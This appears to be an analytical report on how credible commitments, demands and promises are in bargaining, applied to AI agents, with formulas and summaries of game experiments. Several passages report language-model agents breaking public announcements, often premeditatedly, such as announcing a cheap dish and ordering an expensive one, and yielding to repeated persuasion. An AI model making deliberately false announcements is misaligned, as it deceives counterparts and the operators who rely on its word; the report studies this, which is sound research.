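*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) models the range between cheap talk and full commitment. A sender publicly announces a rule for reporting on something the receiver cannot see. With a fixed probability, called credibility, the report follows the rule. Otherwise the sender looks at the facts and sends whatever message suits it. The receiver sees the message but not how it was chosen. Credibility ranges from 0, which is cheap talk, to 1, which is full commitment.

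In the paper's main example, a head of state wants a firm to invest in her country and asks the central bank to report on the economy, which is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm makes a large investment, worth 2 to her, if it is at least 75% sure that the economy is good. It invests nothing if it is more than 75% sure that the economy is bad. Otherwise, it makes a small investment, worth 1 to her. These rules assume that the firm chooses the option she prefers when it is exactly at a threshold.

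If the bank is fully credible, the leader does best with a deliberately imprecise report that is favourable three times in four when the economy is good and one time in four when it is bad. After a favourable report, the firm is exactly 75% sure that the economy is good and makes a large investment. After an unfavourable one, it is 25% sure and still makes a small investment. The leader gets 1.5 on average.

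Now suppose that she can override the bank a third of the time. Whenever she does, she will send the favourable message, so a favourable message under the blurred rule no longer convinces the firm. She can make it convincing again by having the bank report the truth whenever she does not interfere. A favourable message then leaves the firm exactly 75% sure, as before. The firm receives a favourable message two times in three and now invests nothing after an unfavourable one, so she gets 4/3 on average.

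Her payoff therefore falls unevenly. It stays at 1.5 while credibility falls from 1 to 3/4, declines gradually to 4/3 as credibility falls to 2/3, and drops to 1 immediately below that. The firm makes the large investment only if it is at least 75% sure, and just below 2/3 even a completely truthful rule leaves it slightly less sure than that after a favourable message. No rule she could announce would then produce the large investment.

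The firm, however, gains from the weaker bank. With full credibility its expected profit is 1/4, the same as without any report. At a credibility of 2/3 it earns 1/3, because the leader has to make up for the firm's mistrust with a more informative report. Lipnowski and colleagues call this productive mistrust.

Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin prove that whenever the ability to commit is worth anything to the sender, its payoff drops abruptly at some level of credibility for some starting belief. Their follow-up, *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (2024), shows that a nearly credible sender usually keeps almost all of its payoff, even if it cannot steer the receiver towards the equilibrium it prefers. The 2019 working-paper version of the original article gives an exception, in which the firm would make an enormous investment only if it were certain that the economy was good. Any doubt about the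 bank makes that certainty impossible, so the leader's payoff immediately falls from 5 to 3/4.

These commitments concern information, while a committed demand or a promise concerns action. The scale still applies, with *h* in place of credibility, and so does the sudden drop, as Aumann's game illustrates. Suppose an agent promises to join but works alone if the promise fails. If *h* is 0.88, its partner joins and the agent expects 8.88, but if *h* is 0.87, the partner works alone and the agent can get at most 7.

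Productive mistrust applies less directly to an AI agent's promise. The firm gains because the leader responds to its doubts with better information. A counterpart that doubts an agent's promise gains only if the agent compensates for the doubt, for example with a better price or a deposit. The model also fixes credibility in advance, whereas a counterpart may be able to lower an agent's credibility by arguing with it.

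The 2019 version lets credibility vary with the state of the world. It finds that, for reports to a large audience, the sender benefits most from a bank that can resist pressure when the news is bad. Similarly, an agent's commitment matters most when breaking it is most tempting, so the average rate at which it holds can mislead. A seller that holds in 95% of quiet negotiations and 40% of hard ones may have a good average, but a buyer can bring the rate down to 40% by making the negotiation hard.

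In the model of the weak central bank, extra credibility never lowers the best payoff available to the sender, but a commitment about actions can leave the person making it worse off. Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2024), in *The Limits of Limited Commitment*, study a leader who must first pick a range for her later action from a fixed menu. She then chooses an action within that range at the same time as a follower chooses his. In one example, a firm that would produce 5/11 without any commitment ends up producing 1/3 and earning less. It accepts this because the only other range on the menu could lead to an even worse outcome. This cannot happen to a leader who is free to leave all her options open. However, the leader in the model always stays within the range she picks, so the model addresses how much a commitment restricts her, not how likely it is to hold.

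### Whether agents' announcements change what they do

The test above requires putting the same agent in the same situation with different announcements. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that comes close. They gave nine models the rules of a one-shot game, told each what it and the other players had publicly announced, and asked for its actual move. The researchers set the announcements themselves, working through the possible combinations. They instructed each model to maximise its own payout.

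The six games are standard ones. In three of them a player has two options:

- Diners who split a bill equally each order a cheap or an expensive dish.
- People decide whether to go to a bar that is enjoyable only if fewer than half of them go.
- Somebody must volunteer or everyone suffers.

In the other three games, each player picks a number from 0 to 5. In the first, fishers share a lake whose fish stock collapses if they catch too much. In the second, players pay into a fund that is multiplied and shared out. In the third, each member of a team chooses how much effort to make, and the lowest effort sets everyone's reward.

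On average, the models broke 56.6% of their announcements. A player that ignored its own announcements would still match them by chance, half the time with two options and one time in six with six. Across the six games, it would break 66.7% of them. The models therefore kept about 43% of their announcements, compared with 33% for such a player. This rough calculation suggests that the average announcement made the announced move about ten percentage points more likely.

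The models differed widely from the average. GPT-5-mini broke 66.7%, and its rate in each game also matches what we would expect if it were indifferent to its announcements. For that model, in these games, an announcement looks like cheap talk in the strict sense. Qwen3-30B broke only 29.4%, and in the public-fund game it always paid in what it had announced, although paying nothing would have earned it more. That could be a kind of commitment, but it could also be weak reasoning, because the model often kept to its announcement even when another move would have paid it more without harming the group.

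Announcing an action can even make an agent less likely to take it. In the bar game with three or four players, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the opposite of its announcement in every scenario. Its announcements were false, but anyone who knew this pattern could have used them to predict its actions perfectly.

Few of these breaches look like deliberate deceit. Shi and colleagues had another model read the explanations given for 20,428 broken announcements. For most of the nine models, the majority of explanations showed little or no sign that the model recognised it had broken its announcement. Explanations can leave out reasoning that affected the choice, but this pattern fits a model that worked out its best move and gave its announcement no weight. The pattern does not fit erosion by persuasion either, since nobody argued with the models.

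The researchers suggest that models which abandon announcements assigned to them would probably also abandon their own. This inference is not very secure, because a model may treat a statement it wrote, and the reasons it gave for it, differently from a line in a prompt.

There is also evidence that messages that don't directly affect payoffs can influence agents considerably. Lore and Heydari's *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (February 2026) studied small models of 7 to 9 billion parameters playing ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. In some runs, the players could exchange a one-sentence message before each round. They were told that messages were not binding and that they should treat the other player's statements with caution.

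Lore and Heydari measured how far the average cooperation rate strayed from a smooth curve from round to round. For Qwen 2.5 7B in a neutral setting, the typical deviation fell from 0.37 without messages to 0.06 with them. Cooperation became steadier in most combinations of model and setting. Falcon 3 7B changed much less, and in three of its six settings the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

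Non-binding messages changed how these agents played. But steady betrayal can also produce a smooth curve, and the measure does not record whether an agent did what it had said. The result therefore shows that messages can affect behaviour, but not that they commit anyone. Lore and Heydari also contrast this result with a theory in which babbling is the only equilibrium when interests diverge. That overstates the theory, since Crawford and Sobel's contractor and client have different interests and still communicate.

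### Planned breaches and changes of mind

To separate planned breaches from erosion, researchers need a record of what the agent intended when it spoke. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to obtain one in *When Agents Lie*. They used the same six games, but with groups of five agents that wrote their own announcements and played for ten rounds. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, read any earlier announcements, made its own public announcement, and then chose its move. If an agent broke an announcement that had already differed from its plan, they counted the breach as premeditated.

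The table shows the percentage of announcements that agents broke in groups where all agents ran on the same model. The figure in brackets is the percentage of those breaches that were premeditated, calculated from the study's breakdown.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting a bill | 97 (100) | 27 (98) | 98 (100) |
| Crowded bar | 49 (32) | 37 (74) | 99 (100) |
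| Shared lake | 74 (54) | 54 (89) | 10 (28) |
| Volunteering | 29 (4) | 62 (44) | 66 (87) |
| Public fund | 26 (92) | 20 (92) | 88 (95) |
| Lowest effort | 15 (76) | 0 (–) | 25 (75) |

The breach rates range from 0% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 98.6% for Llama-4-Maverick. The study's conclusion mistakenly attributes that whole range to a single model. Each model's own rates still vary greatly between games, so a counterpart could not predict a model's rate in one game from a test of it in another.

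A low breach rate also does not show that an announcement binds. In the lowest-effort game, Claude agents announced and delivered full effort in every round. An agent gains nothing by misleading the others about its effort, and full effort is its best choice if everyone else makes it, so cheap talk is enough to produce this result.

A change over time shows the same thing. When Claude and GPT-5.2 agents shared a bill, nearly all of them at first announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. They kept ordering the expensive dish, but by the fourth round they announced it truthfully, and the trustworthiness scores they gave one another had risen from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5. The agents had gone from resembling seller A in the earlier table to resembling seller B. Anyone who tracked only *h* would have seen their commitments become reliable, even though their orders had not changed.

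Across all the groups in the table combined, about four in five breaches were premeditated. The share was lower in several games with moderate breach rates, and GPT-5.2 had planned almost none of its breaches in the volunteering game. In some groups, an agent announced what it had planned and then did something else in as many as a third of rounds. These cases come closest to erosion, because the announcement matched the agent's stated intention. But nobody had tried to talk the agent out of its plan. It had read the announcements that came after its own and may have worked out a better response to them.

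Agents also changed their minds in the other direction. In the crowded-bar game, Claude agents planned to break their announcements but then kept them in 22% of rounds. The announcements may have led them to keep their word, but the game has only two options, so an agent that abandoned its plan for any reason would have done the same.

The private plans are weak evidence of intent. Shi and colleagues caution that a plan is text the model generated and may not reflect the computation that produced the move. The prompts may also have encouraged planned deception, because they included separate questions about what the agent would do and what it would announce, which hints that the two could differ. The agent then saw its plan again before it moved, which would make the move more likely to follow the plan. Since the experiment contained no persuasion, a high share of planned breaches cannot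 show that erosion is rare.

The study also mixed models within a group, and some responded to announcements very differently. In the bill-splitting game, a single Llama agent among four GPT-5.2 agents earned 0.82 a round when it announced first, while the others averaged 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 while they averaged 2.62. The Llama agent tended to order the cheap dish when the others announced that they would, as if the announcements were binding. The others ordered the expensive dish whatever the Llama agent announced. The gap in earnings appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. It was larger when the Llama agent announced last and so had more announcements to trust.

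The interpretation is based on the agents' behaviour, and it does not fit every mix of agents, since two Llama agents placed among three GPT-5.2 agents earned more than the others. But if it is partly right, an agent's own habits are a poor guide to what another agent's announcement means. A buyer whose model treats announcements as binding could concede 0.8 to a seller that would have immediately accepted 0.5.

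## What a commitment is worth when it may not hold

When a seller that usually sticks to its demands asks for 0.8, the buyer has to compare the 0.2 on offer with what it could expect to get by arguing. The formulas and figures below are this report's own illustration, not a published result, but economists have built models on the same idea. In *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, for example, negotiators declare that they will reject anything below a stated minimum, and each declaration binds with a fixed probability.

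The seller and the buyer again have a surplus of 1 to divide. The seller demands a share *x*, which leaves the buyer 1 − *x*. The buyer can accept or, at a cost *c*, press the seller, which means trying to talk it out of its demand. The seller holds to its demand with probability *h*. Otherwise it gives way, and the buyer gets a share *d*. In the examples, *d* is 0.5 and pressing is free unless otherwise stated.

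In the simplest case, only the seller has made a commitment, the buyer can press only once, and both know all these numbers and care only about their average gain. The value of *h* also stays the same whatever the buyer writes. That is a simplification, but perhaps not a large one, since Sadab and colleagues suggest, based on their $100 games, that rephrasing a request gains an attacker little.

### If a refused offer lapses

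Suppose that the buyer loses the offer if it presses and the seller holds, perhaps because another customer takes the goods. Pressing then gets the buyer *d* with probability 1 − *h* and nothing otherwise. The buyer accepts the demand if

1 − *x* ≥ (1 − *h*) × *d* − *c*

The largest demand the buyer will accept is therefore 1 − (1 − *h*) × *d* + *c*, capped at 1. This comes to 0.5 if *h* is 0, 0.75 if *h* is 0.5, and 0.9 if *h* is 0.8. A seller that gives way half the time can get three quarters of the surplus, because a certain 0.25 is worth as much to the buyer as an even chance of 0.5.

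If pressing the seller costs the buyer something, the seller can demand that much more. When pressing costs 0.05, a seller with an *h* of 0.8 can ask for 0.95. Even a seller that always gives way can ask for 0.55, because the buyer would pay 0.05 to avoid the argument.

In the earlier table, announcing a demand raises seller C's *h* from 0.1 to 0.6, which raises the most it can get from 0.55 to 0.8. Seller B's *h* is 0.9 with or without an announcement, so it gains nothing by making one, but it can get 0.95 if the buyer knows how stubborn it is.

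The same inequality gives the lowest hold probability at which a demand works. For a demand of 0.8 it is 0.6, because refusing then gives a 40% chance of 0.5, which is worth the same as the 0.2 on offer. Daniel Ellsberg called this threshold the critical risk in lectures he gave in 1959. Casselman, in *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion*, explains it with Ellsberg's story of a New York bank teller who read a note threatening to splash him with acid unless he handed over money. Suppose the teller loses 20 if he hands over the money, 100 if he is splashed with acid, and nothing if he refuses and the robber does not act. He should hand over the money if he thinks the robber is more than 20% likely to carry out the threat.

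Schelling derived an equivalent threshold. If the target of a threat gains 1 by defying it unpunished and loses *X* if punished, the threat works as long as the probability of punishment is above 1/(1 + *X*). The teller would either save 20 or lose a further 80 by refusing, so *X* is 80/20, or 4, and the threshold is again one in five.

Schelling also saw an advantage in threats that their makers might not carry out. Any threat can fail, for instance because the target never received it or has unusual preferences, and carrying it out then harms its maker. Suppose one buyer in ten presses the seller whatever it believes about *h*. If the seller demands 0.8 and always holds, it gets 0.72 on average. If it holds 60% of the time, it gets 0.74, because it sometimes settles with the buyer that always presses. This advantage disappears if the seller can raise its demand as *h* rises, because a seller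 that always holds can then demand almost everything and average about 0.9.

### If the offer stays open

The buyer can often argue without losing the offer. If it argues for half and fails, it can still accept 0.2, and the seller would rather have 0.8 than nothing. To turn the buyer away at that point, the seller would need a second commitment, this one to reject a deal that meets its own demand, and persuasion could undo that commitment too.

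The buyer now risks only the cost of pressing. If it succeeds, it gets *d* instead of 1 − *x*, so it presses if

(1 − *h*) × (*d* − (1 − *x*)) > *c*

When the buyer presses, the seller's commitment holds with probability *h*. The seller gets *x* if it holds and 1 − *d* if it gives way, so the seller expects *h* × *x* + (1 − *h*) × (1 − *d*). With *x* = 0.8, *h* = 0.8 and *d* = 0.5, that is 0.74, compared with 0.5 if the seller had made no commitment. The buyer averages 0.26, so the two still share the whole surplus.

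Pressing raises the buyer's average by 0.06 in this example. If pressing cost more than that, the buyer would accept at once and the seller would get its full 0.8. When a refused offer lapses, the same buyer would not press even if doing so were free, because it would give up a certain 0.2 for a one-in-five chance of 0.5.

A seller that expects free pressing might as well ask for more. If it demands just under 1 and *h* is still 0.8, it averages about 0.9, the same as the largest demand it could get accepted if the offer lapsed. But its result varies, because it gets nearly the whole surplus four times in five and half the surplus otherwise, instead of 0.9 every time. The calculation also assumes that a larger demand is as likely to hold as a smaller one, which is doubtful because a demand for the whole surplus is easier to argue against.

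The next table shows the seller's average share at different hold probabilities when pressing is free. In the last column, the seller chooses the largest demand the buyer will accept.

| *h* | Demands 0.8, offer lapses | Demands 0.8, offer stays open | Fits its demand to *h*, offer lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
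| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

If the demand is fixed at 0.8 and the offer lapses, a moderately reliable commitment is worse than none. When *h* is below 0.6, the buyer presses, so the seller never gets 0.8 and loses the deal each time it holds firm. At 0.6 the buyer stops pressing, and the seller's share jumps from about 0.2 to 0.8. An operator would therefore be worse off telling its agent to accept no less than 0.8 if the agent followed that instruction half the time. If the same agent demanded 0.75, the buyer would accept.

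Calabuig and colleagues (2004) find something similar in a longer bargaining game, in which a seller and a buyer face an uncertain deadline. The seller always gains from being able to commit, even if the commitment is easy to revoke, and costly delays arise only if revoking it is expensive enough. The seller in that model chooses whether to commit, but an agent with a fixed instruction from its operator may not have that choice.

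People who can commit seem to ask for less than these formulas allow. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, had pairs of participants divide €12. A proposer made a take-it-or-leave-it offer to a responder. In one version, the responder could first commit irrevocably to reject any offer below a stated amount. If they failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing. A purely self-interested responder would demand €10, because the proposer would then get €2 either way. Instead, responders demanded about half of the money or slightly more. Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity explain this best.

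*Pre-Commitment in Bargaining with Endogenous Credibility* (Chen, Wang and Zong, 2023) reports another experiment, in which participants chose both a minimum and the penalty they would pay for accepting less. Proposers were more likely to give in and offer more when the penalty was high enough to make the commitment fully credible. This is the direction the formulas predict, but fewer than 40% of participants chose a penalty that high. The formulas are therefore a better guide to the most a committed party can get than to what it will ask for.

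### When to rely on a promise

A promise presents the counterpart with a different choice. It has to decide whether to spend something before it knows if the agent will perform. Suppose that a customer pays a supplier's agent an amount *I* in advance. The customer receives something worth *R* if the agent keeps its promise and *S* if it doesn't, where *S* might be a refund or a partial delivery. On average it receives *h* × *R* + (1 − *h*) × *S*. This covers the payment if

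*h* ≥ (*I* − *S*) / (*R* − *S*)

If the customer pays 60 for something worth 100 and gets nothing back after a breach, the customer should rely on promises that hold at least 60% of the time. A refund of 30 lowers the threshold to about 43%, because the customer then risks 30 to gain 40.

The relevant *h* is the one for the setting where the supplier's agent works. A customer that tested the agent in a private conversation could overestimate how well its promises hold in a busy company chat like the one Wei and colleagues simulated, where other people can try to cancel them.

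If the price is fixed at 60 with no refund, the customer buys nothing when *h* is 0.59 and pays the full 60 when *h* is 0.6. A small difference in reliability therefore changes the supplier's revenue by 60 if it crosses this threshold, and otherwise has no effect on it. The customer's expected gain rises gradually, from zero at the threshold to 20 when *h* is 0.8.

If the customer and supplier can negotiate the price, the jump disappears. The customer will pay up to 50 for a promise that holds 50% of the time and up to 59 for one that holds 59% of the time, so each percentage point of reliability adds 1 to the most the supplier can charge.

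If the customer can choose how much to buy, its spending rises gradually with *h*, the probability that the supplier delivers, only if the first purchases are worth more than later ones. Suppose it can place up to ten orders that each cost 6 and return 10 if the supplier delivers. Each order is worth placing only if *h* is above 0.6, so the customer places all ten or none. But if the customer gets back 20 times the square root of what it spends, and nothing after a breach, it does best to spend 100 × *h*². That is 25 when *h* is 0.5, 36 when *h* is 0.6 and 64 when *h* is 0.8.

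Schelling pointed out that a promise costs its maker something if it works, while a threat does so only if it fails. The seller whose demand succeeds never has to turn down an offer, so a firmer commitment costs it nothing in that deal, but a supplier that keeps its promises more often has to deliver more often. If delivery costs 40 and the price is fixed at 60, the supplier averages a profit of 36 per sale at an *h* of 0.6 but only 28 at an *h* of 0.8. Unless a damaged reputation or a refund makes breaches expensive, it has no reason to be more reliable than the threshold requires. If the price instead rose to match the promise's full value to the customer, the same increase in *h* would raise its average profit from 36 to 48.

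For the same reason, someone may want to promise less than a whole favour. Schelling suggested that if the only favour available is larger than necessary and cannot be divided, the person promising it can offer a chance of it by lottery. A promise that holds 80% of the time is worth the same to the recipient, on average, as an 80% chance of the favour. But unlike someone with a lottery ticket, the customer may not know the odds and may have paid for a certainty.

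### When the counterpart is wrong about *h*

A buyer acts on its own estimate of the probability that a commitment will hold, which may differ from the true probability. The bank teller had only a note and the sight of a colourless liquid to judge whether the glass on his ledge held acid, and he handed over $3,420. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, Ellsberg (1968, a reprint of the lecture) treated the victim's estimates of payoffs and risks as subjective, and therefore concluded that successful blackmail is an art rather than a matter of logic.

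The next table shows what happens if the seller demands 0.9, a refused offer lapses, and pressing is free. This demand fits a buyer that believes *h* is 0.8.

| True *h* | Believed *h* | Buyer's choice | Seller's average | Buyer's average | Chance of impasse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | Accepts | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | Presses | 0.10 | 0.10 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | Accepts | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0% |
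| 0.5 | 0.5 | Presses | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |

In the second row, the buyer thinks that pressing is worth 0.25, so it turns down 0.1. The seller holds four times in five, and the deal is lost each time. The seller loses 0.8 on average from the buyer's mistake, but the buyer loses nothing, because at the true *h* of 0.8 pressing is worth the same 0.1 it gave up. The buyer would therefore gain nothing by finding out how reliable this seller is, so the seller has to prove it.

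A seller that cannot prove its reliability does better by basing its demand on how reliable the buyer thinks it is. If it asks for 0.75, the doubtful buyer accepts and the seller loses 0.15 rather than 0.8, but being reliable earns it nothing extra in that deal.

The third row shows the opposite mistake, in which a buyer overestimates *h* and accepts 0.1 when it could have averaged 0.25 by pressing. No deal is lost, but the seller gains the 0.15 the buyer gave up, plus the surplus that impasses would have destroyed. The mistake may also last, because a buyer that never presses won't see the seller give way.

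So what the seller can get depends on the believed *h*, while the loss from a mistake depends on both the believed and the true *h*. Mistakes matter much less if the offer stays open, because a buyer that wrongly expects the seller to give way loses only what it spent on one attempt and then takes the original offer.

For a promise at a fixed price, a mistake about how likely it is to hold matters only if it puts the customer on the wrong side of the threshold. In the example with a threshold of 0.6, a customer that believes 0.7 when the truth is 0.9 still buys, as it should. A customer that believes 0.5 when the truth is 0.8 passes up an average gain of 20, and the supplier loses a sale. One that believes 0.8 when the truth is 0.4 buys and loses 20 on average.

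People may not estimate these probabilities carefully. In the experiments in *Outcomes and expectations in dilemmas of trust*, participants often decided whether to trust someone without looking up what that person would gain by betraying them. They understood that temptation makes betrayal more likely but underestimated how much. They also gave too little weight to their own expectations and focused on what they might win or lose. A customer with the same habit might look closely at the refund but barely consider the supplier's other customers, who may be pressing for the same delivery slot.

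### Risk aversion and delay

When the other party dislikes risk, a committed demand is worth more because a buyer takes a risk by refusing it, but a promise is worth less because a customer takes a risk by relying on it.

Suppose the buyer values a share by its square root, a standard way to represent a moderate dislike of risk. If the offer lapses and pressing is free, the buyer accepts a demand *x* if 1 − *x* is at least (1 − *h*)² × *d*. The largest demand it accepts rises from 0.75 to about 0.88 when *h* is 0.5, and from 0.9 to 0.98 when *h* is 0.8. If the offer stays open and pressing is free, the buyer's dislike of risk doesn't affect its decision, because pressing can't leave it worse off than the original offer.

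The seller may also dislike risk. If it demands the most it thinks the buyer will accept and is slightly wrong, it can lose nearly everything, so a cautious seller asks for less. Rasmusen (2020) models two bargainers who each choose how tough to be, knowing that toughness increases the chance that talks break down. The more risk-averse of the two gets the smaller share.

Researchers have measured the effect for promises in people. In *Betrayal Aversion*, Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008) asked students in six countries to choose between a guaranteed 10 points and relying on another participant, who could either give them 15 points and keep 15, or give them 8 and keep 22. By the formula above, they should rely on the other participant if the chance of getting 15 is at least 2/7, or about 29%.

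The researchers asked each student for the lowest chance they would accept. When a lottery decided the result and nobody else was involved, the average answer was about 45%. Risk aversion therefore raised the threshold by 16 percentage points. The average was about 40% when a lottery decided both participants' payoffs, and 55% when the other participant chose. Bohnet and colleagues attribute that 15-point difference to betrayal aversion, a dislike of being let down by a person beyond the dislike of losing money. The difference was positive in all six countries and statistically significant in four.

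They express betrayal aversion as an extra loss *b*, measured as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst results. A threshold of *s* then rises to (*s* + *b*)/(1 + *b*). Their averages imply a *b* of about one third, which would raise the threshold in the supplier example from 0.6 to 0.7. This is only a rough estimate for AI agents, because the students were relying on other people. The effect might be weaker for a promise that eroded than for one broken intentionally. Bohnet and colleagues cite survey evidence that people feel worse about an intentional betrayal than about an accidental failure with the same consequences.

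Customers may also respond differently to a refund. In *The Elasticity of Trust*, Bohnet, Herrmann and Zeckhauser found that when betrayal became less likely or less costly, willingness to trust changed more among people in Switzerland and the United States than among people in Kuwait, Oman and the United Arab Emirates. An offer to refund 30 could therefore persuade one customer but not another, even though the formula gives both the same threshold.

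Delay falls between an offer that lapses and one that stays open. Suppose that after a failed attempt the buyer can still take the seller's offer, but has to wait, and that waiting reduces its value to a fraction *δ* of what it was. The largest demand the buyer accepts without pressing is then

1 − ((1 − *h*) × *d* − *c*) / (1 − *h* × *δ*)

With an *h* of 0.8 and free pressing, the highest demand the buyer will accept without pressing is 0.9 if waiting destroys the whole value, about 0.83 if it destroys half, and about 0.64 if it destroys a tenth. If waiting destroys none of the value, the buyer will press against any demand above 0.5. A seller can still ask for more and let the buyer press, as it would with an offer that stays open, but it then bears its share of the loss from delay.

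A patient buyer therefore loses less to a committed seller than an impatient buyer does. In *Patience Is Power*, Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2024) ran a bargaining experiment in which each round of disagreement delayed payment by a week or a month, and found that patience is a significant source of bargaining power. An AI agent does not get tired of waiting, but its patience in this sense depends on how much delay hurts its operator. If the operator needs the goods by Friday, *δ* is low however long the agent could keep talking.

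## How the counterpart's own pressure changes the odds

The formulas above allow the buyer one attempt at persuasion and treat *h* as fixed. But a buyer can usually argue again after a refusal, so the *h* it should use depends partly on how hard it intends to try. A seller that gives way to one message in twenty is very reliable against a buyer that asks once, but much less reliable against one that keeps asking.

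### Who has a reason to press

Someone facing a committed demand wants the agent to drop it, while someone who has been promised something wants the promise kept but may push for more. A customer whose supplier has promised 50 units on Friday might argue for 60, or for delivery on Thursday. If the supplier's agent agrees to more than its operator can deliver, the customer has a bigger promise that is less likely to be kept.

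Third parties may want either kind of commitment broken. Rival customers compete for delivery slots, and later buyers would benefit if the first buyer broke the demand for 0.8, because they could then point to the lower price. Attempts by third parties are a particular problem for the beneficiary of a promise, who usually can't see them or control how many there are. Suppose each rival asks once, with an independent 5% chance of getting the promise dropped. A customer that needs an *h* of at least 0.6 can rely on the promise with nine rivals, when *h* is 0.63, but not with ten, when it is just under 0.6.

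### Independent and mixed chances

Suppose the seller demands 0.8 and leaves its offer open however often the buyer argues. The buyer would get 0.2 by accepting and 0.5 if the seller gave way, so successful persuasion would gain it 0.3. Each attempt reduces the buyer's payoff by 0.01. All numbers in this example are illustrative.

If each attempt to persuade the agent has an independent 5% chance of success, the commitment survives *n* attempts with probability 0.95ⁿ, which is about 0.60 after ten attempts and 0.36 after twenty.

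Suppose instead that 60% of sellers never yield, while the other 40% have a 12.5% chance of yielding to each attempt, and the buyer can't tell which kind it faces. The first attempt still succeeds 5% of the time, because 0.4 × 0.125 is 0.05. But the probability that a seller holds out through *n* attempts is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.875ⁿ, which is 0.63 after twenty. A test that sent each seller a single message could not distinguish this population from the first.

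The buyer should try again as long as the chance of success times the gain exceeds the cost *c*. With a gain of 0.3 and a cost of 0.01, the chance must be above 3.3%. A buyer facing the constant 5% therefore keeps trying until it succeeds, because a refusal doesn't change the chance that the next attempt works. On average it needs twenty attempts, so it spends 0.2 to gain 0.3.

In the mixed population, each refusal is evidence about the seller. A robust seller is certain to refuse *n* times, while a yielding one does so with probability 0.875ⁿ. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the seller is robust after *n* refusals is

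0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.875ⁿ)

After ten refusals, the probability that the seller is the unyielding kind is 0.6 / 0.705, or 0.85. The chance that the next attempt works is 12.5% of the remaining probability that the seller is the yielding kind.

| Failed attempts | Share of commitments still holding | Probability that the seller never yields | Chance that the next attempt works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 5.0% |
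| 1 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 4.6% |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 3.9% |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 3.2% |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 1.9% |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.6% |

After five failures, the chance that another attempt will work has fallen below 3.3%, so the buyer gives up and accepts 0.2. About 80% of commitments survive, and the seller averages 0.74. The buyer spends an average of 0.046 on pressing and gains 0.058, so it ends up only about 0.013 better off than if it had accepted at once.

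Real agents are unlikely to fall neatly into two groups. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) studies a similar question, how often a language model solves each problem in a set at least once in *k* attempts. Its theorems show that, over many attempts, how fast the remaining failures disappear depends on how many problems have a close to zero chance of being solved in a single attempt. The average chance doesn't determine this rate.

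The same mathematics applies to persuasion. Suppose sellers' chances of yielding still average 5% but vary smoothly, with most near zero and none exactly zero. If they follow a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 19, a convenient choice, the share of commitments still holding after *n* attempts is 19/(19 + *n*), or 0.49 after twenty. The buyer stops after ten failures, when about two thirds of commitments have survived. If the cost of an attempt fell to 0.001, the buyer would make 280 attempts and only 6% would survive. In the population with two groups, the share would never fall below 60%, however many attempts the buyer made.

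### When attempts cost almost nothing

If the seller yields with a constant chance *y* per attempt, *y* replaces 1 − *h* in the earlier condition for pressing. The largest demand the buyer won't press is therefore

1 − *d* + *c*/*y*

capped at 1. The seller would get 1 − *d* without any commitment, so its leverage is *c*/*y*. That is also the average cost of wearing the seller down, since success takes 1/*y* attempts on average and each costs *c*. In the example, the seller can ask for 0.7. If it insists on 0.8, the buyer keeps pressing until it gives way, and the seller ends up with 0.5.

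As attempts become free, this leverage disappears for any *y* above zero. Suppose the surplus is $1,000 and a message costs the buyer one cent. A seller that yields to one attempt in a thousand can then ask for only $10 more than half, even though a test with a single message would give its commitment an *h* of 0.999. If attempts are free, the commitment is worth no more than cheap talk, although it still affects the seller's replies.

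The mixed population does not collapse in the same way, because 60% of its sellers never yield, however many free attempts the buyer makes. The buyer eventually persuades all the others, so a demand of 0.8 averages 0.68, the same as for a single attempt with an *h* of 0.6. When a buyer can press without limit, the relevant *h* is the share of sellers that never yield, not the 95% that refuse the first message.

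### Whether agents yield at a constant rate

Sadab and colleagues ran 1,049 games over $100. The holder gave something in its first reply in 398 of them (38%), first gave something later in 159, and never gave anything in 492. When the holder gave nothing in its first reply, each further request had roughly a 3% chance of getting something. If each of the ten possible requests had had a 38% chance, only about nine games would have ended with nothing given.

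The count includes gifts of a few dollars, and 35 games ended with no gift because the requester's software failed on the first turn. Neither is nearly enough to explain a fall from 38% to 3%. The pattern fits some holders giving in immediately and most of the others never giving in, as the clustered outcomes in those games also suggested.

Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, found a similar pattern when nobody was pressing the agent. They adapted the Stanford marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and get two. At each of twenty steps, an agent chose between taking a small reward and waiting for a larger one. They ran the test 84,540 times with eight models.

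About 6.2% of agents took the small reward at the first step, and 17.6% had done so by the end. If the risk had stayed at 6.2% at every step, about 72% of runs would have failed. Much of the difference must come from mixing different agents and instructions. Of the 13,780 failures whose stated reasons were classified, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite accounted for 4,545 and GPT-4o-mini for 15. Agents told to play a child had more than eight times the odds of failing at any given step as those told to play an adult.

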